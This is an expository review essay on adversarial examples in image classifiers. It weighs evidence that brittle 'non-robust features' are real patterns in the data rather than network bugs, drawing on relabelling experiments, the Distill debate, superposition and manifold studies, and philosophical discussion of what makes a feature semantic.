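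With the robust network's perturbations, the new network learned the shifted labels from the visible content, as a person would. The effect therefore requires perturbations that change a standard network's answer, and perturbing and relabelling the pictures is not enough by itself. Even with those perturbations, the new network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of the test pictures, so it had not completely ignored the visible content.

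The result has held up well. Networks trained on the randomly relabelled pictures also scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures that other researchers collected separately, and networks trained on the systematically relabelled pictures scored 44%. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with random relabelling and 33.4% with systematic relabelling.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five sets of medical images, with an ∞-norm budget of 4/255. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Doubling the budget raised accuracy on some sets and lowered it on others, but accuracy stayed well above chance.

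### Useful for what?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness as its correlation with the correct label within one collection of pictures, and that correlation may not hold when conditions change. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the medical test pictures, added noise or changed the contrast, most of the networks trained on relabelled pictures did only slightly better than chance. Networks trained on the original pictures also lost much of their accuracy. On the tissue slides, their accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while that of robust networks fell from 76.08% to 45.78%.

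Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels, such as those trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They rebuilt the photographs in Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, once from the responses of a robust network and once from those of a standard network. They trained networks on each rebuilt set in several ways and divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained the same way on the original photographs.

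| Training method | Rebuilt from robust network | Rebuilt from standard network |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Without labels, by matching altered copies of a picture | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Without labels, by removing noise from pictures | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. Their experiment shows that these features are useful for fewer purposes than robust ones. This is consistent with the finding that they predict labels, because a pattern can be a good clue to the label without helping much to fill in a picture or remove noise from it.

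### When the data and the norm disagree about what is small

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple task that makes the source of the vulnerability easy to see. Each input x is a list of numbers drawn from one of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same shape but opposite centres, μ and −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the distributions spread in each direction. The classifier that best fits the data outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a small difference there is more informative.

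The fitted classifier therefore measures a step v by its Mahalanobis distance, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), rather than its 2-norm, √(vᵀv). The Mahalanobis distance gives the step's length in standard deviations of the data.

For example, suppose each input has just two numbers:

- x₁ has a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.
- x₂ has a mean of 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

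The best weights are 1/1² = 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for x₂. An attacker with a 2-norm budget of 0.2 can change either number by 0.2. Both changes are the same size in the 2-norm, but the change to x₁ is a fifth of a standard deviation, while the change to x₂ is four standard deviations, enough to move an input from the centre of one class to the centre of the other.

x₁ is a robust feature as defined earlier, since the attack only lowers its usefulness from 0.71 to 0.57. The attack lowers the usefulness of x₂ from 0.89 to −0.89, so x₂ is non-robust, even though it is the more useful feature without the attack.

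Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against such an attacker leaves the learned centres unchanged but replaces the covariance with:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

I is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in every direction. λ gets smaller as the budget grows, and is about 21 for a budget of 0.2 in the example above. A larger budget therefore makes the classifier treat all directions more alike, as the 2-norm does. The proof uses a slightly relaxed attacker, whose budget limits the average size of the perturbations.

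| Classifier | Weight on x₂ relative to x₁ | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 99% | 9% |
| Robust | 1.8 | 88% | 78% |

The robust classifier loses 11 points of ordinary accuracy because it discards most of the information in x₂. Its weights also point closer to the direction of the line between the two centres, at an angle of about 56 degrees instead of 83. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this result for the general task, and offer it as a reason the pixel changes that most affect a robust network tend to look more meaningful to people.

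Ilyas and colleagues also proved that, for a given total variance, an attacker penalized by the 2-norm of its perturbations does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction. In this model, vulnerability is a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the norm that limits the attacker. They describe the norm as a notion of similarity that humans chose, which is true, but the mathematics doesn't depend on how similar two inputs look to a person.

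Results about Gaussian data may also not carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian task on which a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy after training on data perturbed by an arbitrarily strong attacker, even if the perturbations make almost all the training labels effectively wrong. This does not happen with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

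### Did visible features leak into the perturbations?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reproduced the relabelling result with his own code. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran also made perturbations that fool a network but carry no predictive pattern, so the relabelling result does not apply to every adversarial example.

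Goh suspected that some of the accuracy came from robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" might make a picture slightly more cat-like in ways that a robust network would also use. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this was possible and gave an example. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1, so it is robust. After random relabelling, the pictures labelled "cat" are half cats, now at 1.1, and half dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, and the average for pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network could learn from that small difference to associate higher values of the feature with cats, which is correct.

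Systematic relabelling removes this possibility, which is one reason Ilyas and colleagues included it. Every picture labelled "cat" then shows a dog and has a feature value of −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" shows a cat and has a value of 0.9. A network that used the feature would learn its association with the labels backwards.

Goh (2019) measured the leak in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten linear features from a robust linear classifier that were provably robust to perturbations with a 2-norm up to 0.25. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures using only these features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures after random relabelling and 6.81% after systematic relabelling. Guessing would give 10%, so robust features had leaked in the first case and had lowered the classifier's accuracy in the second.

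Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Above the 10% expected from guessing, the leak accounts for 13.5 of the 53.3 points, or about a quarter. The true share could be larger if more complex robust features also leak. It could also be smaller, because Goh guaranteed robustness only up to 0.25, while the perturbations could be as large as 0.5, so some of his features may be non-robust at 0.5.

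Goh concluded that the result from random relabelling should be treated with caution, but that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy after systematic relabelling. The medical results need the same caution, because Mouton and colleagues used only random relabelling.

### Goh's two examples

The relabelling experiments indicate that useful non-robust features exist, but don't show what they look like. Goh looked for examples in a simple case, linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He broke the pictures down into uncorrelated patterns, ranging from coarse to fine. The finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and none stood out as both useful and non-robust. However, he found two ways to build such features by combining patterns.

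Goh's first method adds up many weak, non-robust patterns, each with the sign that matches the label. Suppose 100 uncorrelated patterns each have a usefulness of 0.05, and an attack lowers each by 2. Their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, while a 2-norm attack still lowers it by 2. The sum is useful and non-robust, although no single pattern is very useful. He considered this method the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

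The second method mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one. Suppose the first has a usefulness of 0.5, which an attack lowers by 0.1, and the second has a usefulness of 0, which an attack lowers by 2. An equal mix has a usefulness of about 0.35, which an attack lowers by about 1.4. This mix meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, but only its robust part predicts the label. The mix could be, for example, the colour of the sky plus irrelevant noise. Goh calls this contamination and considers it a flaw in the definition.

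Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows contaminated features, which mix a signal such as the colour of the sky with noise, but argued that these could not produce the experiment's systematic result. An attack on such a feature would reverse only the noise. The sky would keep its colour but get the wrong label, so a network trained on these pictures would fail on ordinary ones. Goh had already noted that the experiment separates contaminated features from other non-robust ones even though the definition does not, and he called finding a definition that does an open problem.

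### What the experiments assume about people

The systematic relabelling result is good evidence that perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels of unaltered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues also claim that people cannot perceive or understand these patterns. Their abstract calls non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", as if incomprehensibility followed from brittleness, but they did not test this on anyone. Mouton and colleagues similarly state that their relabelled medical pictures would look unchanged to a radiologist, but they did not ask any radiologists.

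Other experiments make part of the assumption plausible. Participants in Redgrave and Czajka's study were poor at spotting attacks about as strong as those on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and Borji's participants could still identify pictures after much larger changes. People would therefore probably agree that the relabelled dog picture shows a dog, and might not notice that anyone had altered it.

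But that judgement is about the whole picture, in which the dog is far stronger than anything the attacker added. The added pattern might still look like part of a cat if someone could see it clearly. A feature can also be brittle and easy to understand, like average brightness, which was non-robust under the usual ∞-norm budget in the example with CIFAR-10 pixels.

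## Do adversarial examples come from the images or from the networks?

The relabelling experiment indicates that some perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels of ordinary photographs. A brittle feature can have a meaning only if it is a pattern of this kind. If a network changes its classification because of a pattern that photographs of cats tend to share, people might be able to work out what the pattern is, but there is no such pattern in the photographs if the change comes from an accident in the network's training.

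### Perturbations that teach nothing

Researchers say that a perturbation transfers when it was made for one network but also fools another. Nakkiran set out to make perturbations that don't transfer. He trained one network on CIFAR-10 as the target, and ten more of the same type from different random starting points. An ordinary attack looks only at the target's loss. His attack minimised a sum of two terms:

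L(f, x + δ, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x + δ, correct class) over the other ten networks

The first term is low when the target f misclassifies the image, and the second is low when the other ten networks still classify it correctly. A pattern that all the networks had learned from the data would cause errors in those ten as well and raise the second term, so the attack has to find a weakness specific to the target.

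Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on newly trained networks, and repeated the systematic relabelling experiment with them.

| Attack | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Relabelling, correct test labels | Relabelling, shifted test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ∞-norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ∞-norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, 2-norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
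| Nakkiran's, 2-norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The perturbations almost always fooled the target network but almost never fooled new networks. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures learned the shifted labels instead of the correct ones.

The attack's second term would bias accuracy downward in the relabelling experiment, because it rewards strengthening patterns of the original class, and those patterns have the wrong label in the relabelled set. Random relabelling largely removes this bias. When Crawford and colleagues tried it with the same kind of attack, the new network's accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations therefore seem to contain almost no information about the class they imitate.

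Nakkiran also built a task with no brittle pattern to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any ∞-norm change up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

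His more basic complaint was that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous". A feature is a function with a value for every possible image, including images that never occur. For any robust feature, one can define another that has the same values on all real images but changes sharply when those images are altered slightly. The second feature is useful and non-robust by definition, but we learn nothing about the images from its existence. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a brittle pattern is in the data.

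Engstrom and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, accepted most of this in their reply. They wrote that they had claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in networks would not remove them all. They had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they result purely from the dataset. They also pointed out that the types of network that learned most from their relabelled pictures had been the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, they noted, because they neither transfer between networks nor help a network learn when the pictures are relabelled.

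Both kinds exist, since both can be made on demand, but how often an ordinary attack produces each kind is a separate question.

### How many are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues define an "adversarial bug" as an adversarial example that does not work by adding or removing features of the data. To find them, they trained four extra copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged the copies' output probabilities. Their measure is:

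(distance between the copies' outputs for the original and the attacked picture) ÷ (average distance between their outputs for ordinary pictures of the two classes)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two lists of probabilities. A value near 1 means the copies' probabilities differ about as much between the original picture and the attacked one as between a real cat and a real dog. A value near 0 means the copies hardly respond to the change, so the weakness is specific to one network.

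They applied the measure to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a collection of photos of house numbers. The table shows the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10.

| ∞-norm budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
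| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

On a standard CIFAR-10 network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, but almost none of those at 8/255 were. The share counted as bugs depends on the cut-off. At 1/255, only 23.1% of attacks had a value below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of attack to lie on a continuum.

The 0.2% at 8/255 describes what an ordinary attack tends to find, not which perturbations exist. Every perturbation that fits within 3/255 also fits within 8/255, so the bugs that the attack found at the smaller budget still exist at the larger one. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring perturbations for nearly every picture at 8/255. When an ordinary attack has the larger budget, following the gradient apparently leads it to patterns that the copies share.

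Two further results suggest that bugs and feature-based attacks work differently. In the first, ordinary adversarial examples made at 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

The second result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10 it cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, and on SVHN from 34.7% to 0.2%. But it did not make the features more robust. The average ∞-norm needed to change a CIFAR-10 picture's features was 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence that bugs and non-robust features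 are separate weaknesses.

However, the four copies used in this measure have the same design, training pictures and training procedure as the attacked network. If all four respond to a perturbation, the random starting point is not the cause, but something about that type of network still could be. The relabelling experiment is the stronger test of whether a pattern is in the data, because it checks the pattern against photographs that no network trained on.

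### Does a real feature have to be useful for everything?

Li and colleagues expect a real feature to help under several kinds of training, including ones without labels. To score a network trained without labels, they froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its responses. The Tiny-ImageNet results described earlier were severe for non-robust features. Those for CIFAR-10 are milder:

| Training method | Rebuilt from robust network | Rebuilt from standard network |
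|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Matching altered copies | 79.1% | 43.3% |
| Removing noise | 83.1% | 51.2% |
| Filling in hidden parts | 89.6% | 30.7% |

*Accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with the original pictures.*

When networks were trained with labels, the non-robust features were slightly more useful than the robust ones, but they lost half or more of their usefulness with the other training methods. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network learns to associate it with a class.

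The comparison with a backdoor is imperfect because non-robust features help a network classify unaltered photographs, which is why they are called features. A backdoor's planted mark doesn't appear in those photographs, so it can't help a network classify them.

The way the pictures were made may explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues write that their program altered unrelated photographs until they copied a network's responses. It could change the photographs without limit when copying the robust network, but only by a 2-norm of 0.5 when copying the standard one. A "cat" rebuilt from the robust network may therefore look like a cat, while one rebuilt from the standard network is a photograph of something else, such as a truck, with a faint pattern on top.

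Learning that pattern barely helps a network trained to fill in or clean up pictures. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the squared variation in a CIFAR-10 picture adds up to about 3,072 × 0.25² = 192. The pattern contributes at most 0.5² = 0.25 of that, or roughly one part in 770, so the network can do its task almost perfectly by learning what objects such as trucks look like. With labels, a network can improve by using any clue that helps predict the label, however faint. Poor results under the other methods could therefore just mean that the pattern is weak.

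Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, taking non-robust features from networks trained without labels and starting from random noise. One of these was a contrastive network, which is trained to match altered copies of the same image. A new network trained on its features reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with contrastive training, but only 18.71% with labels. Each training method seems to learn its own non-robust features, which the other methods mostly miss. This suggests that the training method selects which patterns a network learns, and is evidence against the idea that labels alone create them.

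Adversarial examples transferred well between three different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design stayed the same. The distinction between methods "is not absolute", though, as Li and colleagues wrote. An attack on the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version, which only pushed the network's responses away from those to the original picture, lowered it to 33.2%.

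A feature that transfers poorly across training methods may still be real. But poor transfer does matter to whether the feature is "semantic", if that means more than predicting the label.

### The same pictures, different networks

If brittle patterns are in the pictures, we might expect them to cause the same mistakes in different networks. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered ImageNet photographs that a standard network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. With one widely used type of network, they found 2,140 such photographs out of 50,000, or 4.3%. For another 10%, only the robust network was wrong. Across 17 robust networks, the share that only the standard network got wrong stayed between about 3% and 5%. They attribute these errors to brittle features that point to the wrong class, which they call "natural jammers".

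Different networks had trouble with different photographs. For two types of network, the photographs that both had trouble with were typically less than 15% of those that at least one had trouble with. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the set that one network had trouble with and added 873 new ones. Transplanting the fine detail of a misclassified photograph onto another photograph caused the second to receive the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time.

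Some of the evidence for jammers is weaker than it looks. Blurring away fine detail corrected 31.8% of the standard network's errors on the listed photographs, but the network got all of those photographs wrong by definition, so changing its answers could correct errors but not add any. Any two networks will also disagree about some borderline pictures, whether or not brittle features are involved. The low overlap is harder to dismiss. It fits Engstrom and colleagues' 2019 point that a dataset can contain useful brittle patterns without every network learning them.

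### Too many features for the space

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores what it has learned. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If a layer outputs n numbers, at most n directions can be at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

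Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. If features i and j have directions fᵢ and fⱼ, activating i by aᵢ also appears to activate j by aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ). Few features are active at once on ordinary pictures, so these false signals are small and the network can learn to ignore them. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with j, choosing each sign so that they all push j the same way, until the sum is too large to ignore. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument about pixels rather than features.

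Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy model that squeezes 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, then x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the 100 features, W is a grid of learned weights, and b holds learned offsets that can suppress small false signals. Suppose the model stores all 100 features at equal strength and spreads them as evenly as possible across its 20 dimensions. Before the offsets and the cut-off at zero are applied, a perturbation of a given 2-norm can change the reading of any one feature by √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 times as much as it could if each feature had its own dimension.

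In the toy model, making features rarer in the training data caused the model to store more of them in superposition, and across 30 models this generally made attacks more damaging. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average overlap between features. The robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

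Gorton and Lewis tested a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network, so they could only change its robustness and look for an effect on superposition, not the reverse. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's responses from a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Reconstruction error fell as robustness increased, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

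They say they can't think of another change that would lower the error, but Ilyas and colleagues' account seems to provide one. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not overlap between features made the network vulnerable.

Under superposition, a perturbation towards "cat" might consist of small amounts of many meaningful features, such as textures and edges, whose only connection is that the network stores them too close to its features for cats. The perturbation would look like noise to a person even though each feature in it was meaningful. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this also explains the relabelling result, because the perturbations encode combinations of features that are useful in themselves. But a new network could presumably learn about real cats from these combinations only if it crowded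 its features together in a similar way.

### When almost anything is close to a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. To sample it, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network's confidence passes 90%.

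They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill, mainly with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along their main directions, the ratio is:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This measure equals 1 if all the variation in a set of CIFAR-10-sized images lies along one direction, and 3,072 if the images vary equally in every direction. For each class, it was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 10 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

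An argument about ellipsoids connects these numbers to adversarial examples. Picture a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D pixel values between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about:

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Two random pixel values differ by 1/6 on average when squared. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, the whole of that difference counts, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts, and R is its typical radius. With D = 3,072, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 509. Salvatore and colleagues put the figure for a full-dimensional one at about 50. (Their formula gives only 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

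The ellipsoid shows why a class gets closer as dimensions are added, but the class is still well outside the leaderboard's budget. A squared distance of 50 is a 2-norm distance of about 7, which is 14 times the budget of 0.5.

A more direct test compared 18 real CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, which lay farther from both random noise and photographs. The participation ratio was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Nearly all the samples looked like noise, except in a few classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, and the participation ratios for those classes were 80, 133 and 140.

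### Are the two sets comparable?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks and people are "exponentially misaligned", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But they compare all the images that a network would classify as cats with a sample of cat photographs, which is a much smaller set than all the images that people would classify as cats.

People still recognise a photograph of a cat after any faint noise is added to it. Random noise with a 2-norm of 2.5 hardly affected the people in Borji's experiment. Every clear photograph of a cat is therefore surrounded by a small ball of images that people would also call a cat. A ball in the space of CIFAR-10 images has all 3,072 dimensions, so the set of images that people call a cat does too. Every network's set is also full-dimensional, however robust the network is, because its confidence changes gradually as the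 pixels change. Dimension in the strict sense therefore does not distinguish people from networks.

The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a sample spreads. Faint noise would barely change it. If cat photographs score 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would raise the score only to about 10.3. But the score depends heavily on where the sampling starts, and the network's samples start as random noise. A million images of random noise, the number of samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, would score about 3,063. The standard network's score of 3,060 therefore mostly reflects the starting noise, which needed very little change before the network classified it as a cat with high confidence.

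That is still a striking difference from people, who would presumably not see a cat in slightly altered noise, but it doesn't compare dimensions. To compare them, someone would have to put people through the same procedure, altering noise until they were confident that it showed a cat. Alternatively, one could restrict the network to photographs. The standard network classified 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, so the photographs it calls cats are mostly the ones that people call cats, and the two sets must have nearly the same dimension.

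The 90% confidence threshold also affects the comparison between networks. Robust networks typically give the photographs they classify correctly only 60% to 70% confidence, so most real cats fall outside a robust network's "cat" manifold. To reach 90%, the sampling has to produce an image that the network rates as more cat-like than a typical photograph of a cat. This alone would put a robust network's samples farther from the starting noise, so part of the trend across the 18 networks may reflect differences in their typical confidence.

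Salvatore and colleagues present their account as deeper than the one based on non-robust features, because robust networks shrink the whole manifold rather than only losing sensitivity to some patterns. But the two accounts may describe the same change. If a faint pattern is enough to make a standard network classify noise with confidence, a network that doesn't respond to faint patterns will need larger changes, and its manifold will lie farther away.

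## What would make a brittle feature semantic?

The relabelling experiments are good evidence that photographs contain brittle patterns that predict their labels. Some researchers call these patterns meaningful because they predict the label, and others call them meaningless because nobody can see what they depict. These descriptions don't conflict, because the first group uses "meaningful" to mean predictive and the second uses it to mean recognizable to people.

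### Four meanings of the word

A feature can be "semantic" in any of these senses:

- **Predictive:** it helps to predict the correct label of new pictures.
- **Recognisable:** people can identify what it depicts.
- **Influential:** it shifts people's judgements, even if they can't identify it.
- **Defining:** it is part of what makes the object the kind of thing it is.

Ilyas and colleagues use two of these senses in one paper. They use the predictive sense when they write that some methods of explaining networks hide features that are "meaningful" to standard models, and the recognisable sense when they say they want explanations to be "human-meaningful". Elsayed and colleagues studied influence in 2018 by testing whether perturbations could mislead people who saw a picture only briefly. Mangal and colleagues call perturbations "semantically meaningless by construction". They seem to mean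 that such a small change cannot alter what the object is, which is closest to the defining sense.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) distinguishes features that define a class from features that are only clues to it. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use their shape, which defines the two classes. It could use clues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces, or clues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters. It could also use features that happen to correlate with the classes in the dataset, such as the background. Freiesleben thinks that networks use all of these, and speculates that the useful features people ignore far outnumber the ones they use.

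### A fur texture that only a magnifier reveals

Suppose the fur in a set of cat photographs has stripes one pixel wide, alternately 0.015 lighter and 0.015 darker than the average around them, and the dog photographs have no such stripes. The stripes are useful because they distinguish the cats from the dogs, but they are non-robust because an attacker can erase them from a cat or add them to a dog by changing each value by 0.015, about half the usual ∞-norm limit of 8/255.

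The stripes are predictive if new photographs of cats have them too. Whether they are recognisable depends on the viewing conditions. They would be too fine and faint to see on an ordinary screen. Viewers who enlarged the picture eight times would probably notice them, but might need to see the rest of the animal to tell that the stripes were fur.

The stripes are not defining, because a hairless cat is still a cat. To find out whether they are influential, someone would have to show people the pictures at normal size, with and without stripes, and compare how often they answer "cat".

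Whiskers and pointed ears aren't defining either, since a cat can lose both. If ancestry makes an animal a cat, no pattern of pixels could be defining. This sense of "semantic" is therefore too strict to separate brittle features from robust ones, at least for animals.

### Does brittle mean meaningless?

A brittle feature can be comprehensible to people, although the abstract by Ilyas and colleagues presents incomprehensibility as a consequence of brittleness. Suppose that a grey-scale scan shows the price 12.50, with a decimal point made of four black pixels on white paper. Erasing the point changes four pixel values by 1 each, which is a change with a 2-norm of √4 = 2. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a 2-norm of 3 in their experiments with larger photographs. An attacker allowed that much change could add or remove decimal points, so a feature that detects them would be non-robust. But anyone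 can read a decimal point, and removing this one multiplies the price by 100.

The same point is robust under an ∞-norm budget of 8/255, because erasing it takes a change of 1. An attacker with that budget could erase only a point so pale that many readers would miss it. For small marks, brittleness under the ∞-norm is therefore a better sign than brittleness under the 2-norm that people can't see a feature. It isn't a reliable sign for features spread over the whole picture, such as average brightness.

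A defender of norm balls could object that erasing the decimal point changes the correct answer, and that researchers try to choose budgets that keep the answer the same. The objection is fair if the task is to read the price. When the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, a feature that settles the label by itself must also hold throughout it, so the feature cannot be non-robust.

But most features are only clues. Suppose the task is to sort scans into receipts and lists of telephone numbers. A decimal point is a good clue that a scan shows a receipt. If an attacker erases it, people can still recognize the receipt from its layout. The label has not changed and the budget was sensible, yet the attacker has removed a clue that anyone could read.

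Conversely, a feature can be easy to see and hard to erase but have little to do with the object being classified. Freiesleben mentions a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

| Feature and label | Brittle? | Predictive? | Recognisable? | Defining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine fur stripes, "cat" | Yes | Yes | When magnified | No |
| Decimal point, "receipt" | Under the 2-norm | Yes | Yes | No |
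| Snow, "wolf" | No | In that collection | Yes | No |

So we can't tell from a feature's brittleness whether it is meaningful in any of the first three senses. The decimal point example doesn't show that the patterns in real perturbations are readable. Only experiments with people can establish whether they are.

### Which patterns can we extend to new cases?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connected non-robust features to a problem in the philosophy of science. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. If that date is 1 January 2030, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but under the first claim emeralds will still be green in 2030, and under the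 second they will be blue. Goodman called a property "projectible" if we may extend it from past cases to new ones, and asked why green is projectible and grue isn't.

One answer is that green is simpler. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) attributes this answer to learning theory, the mathematics behind machine learning, which favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains Goodman's reply that simplicity depends on the language we start with. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue before 2030 and green afterwards. They would have to define green as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", and would think green the more complicated property.

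Goodman concluded that we prefer the word "green" only because we have long used it. W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, thought the preference was less arbitrary, because evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. The features that strike us as natural therefore have some record of success.

Buckner accepts that this gives us some reason to trust natural features, but points out that it gives no reason to reject others. Quine himself expected scientists in mature fields to gradually give up our innate sense of similarity and keep whatever features made their theories succeed. A neural network doesn't start from that innate sense, so it might find projectible features that people would never notice. Buckner argues that if using these features improved prediction and control, Quine's followers should welcome them, though explanations based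 on them might never give people a feeling of understanding.

In work on adversarial examples, Nakkiran points out that any robust feature has a brittle counterpart. We can't tell the two apart using ordinary pictures, just as we can't tell green from grue using emeralds examined before 2030.

The relabelling experiments are better evidence than that, because the networks also did far better than chance on test pictures that other researchers had collected separately. So some brittle patterns have already carried over to new photographs. It is still unclear how much the photographs can differ before the patterns stop working.

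Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, tested one such difference, though their subject is prediction in science rather than adversarial examples. They trained networks to detect breast cancer in lymph-node tissue, using slides from one Dutch hospital. On other slides from that hospital, the networks had an average chance of 0.98 of rating a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one. The average was 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

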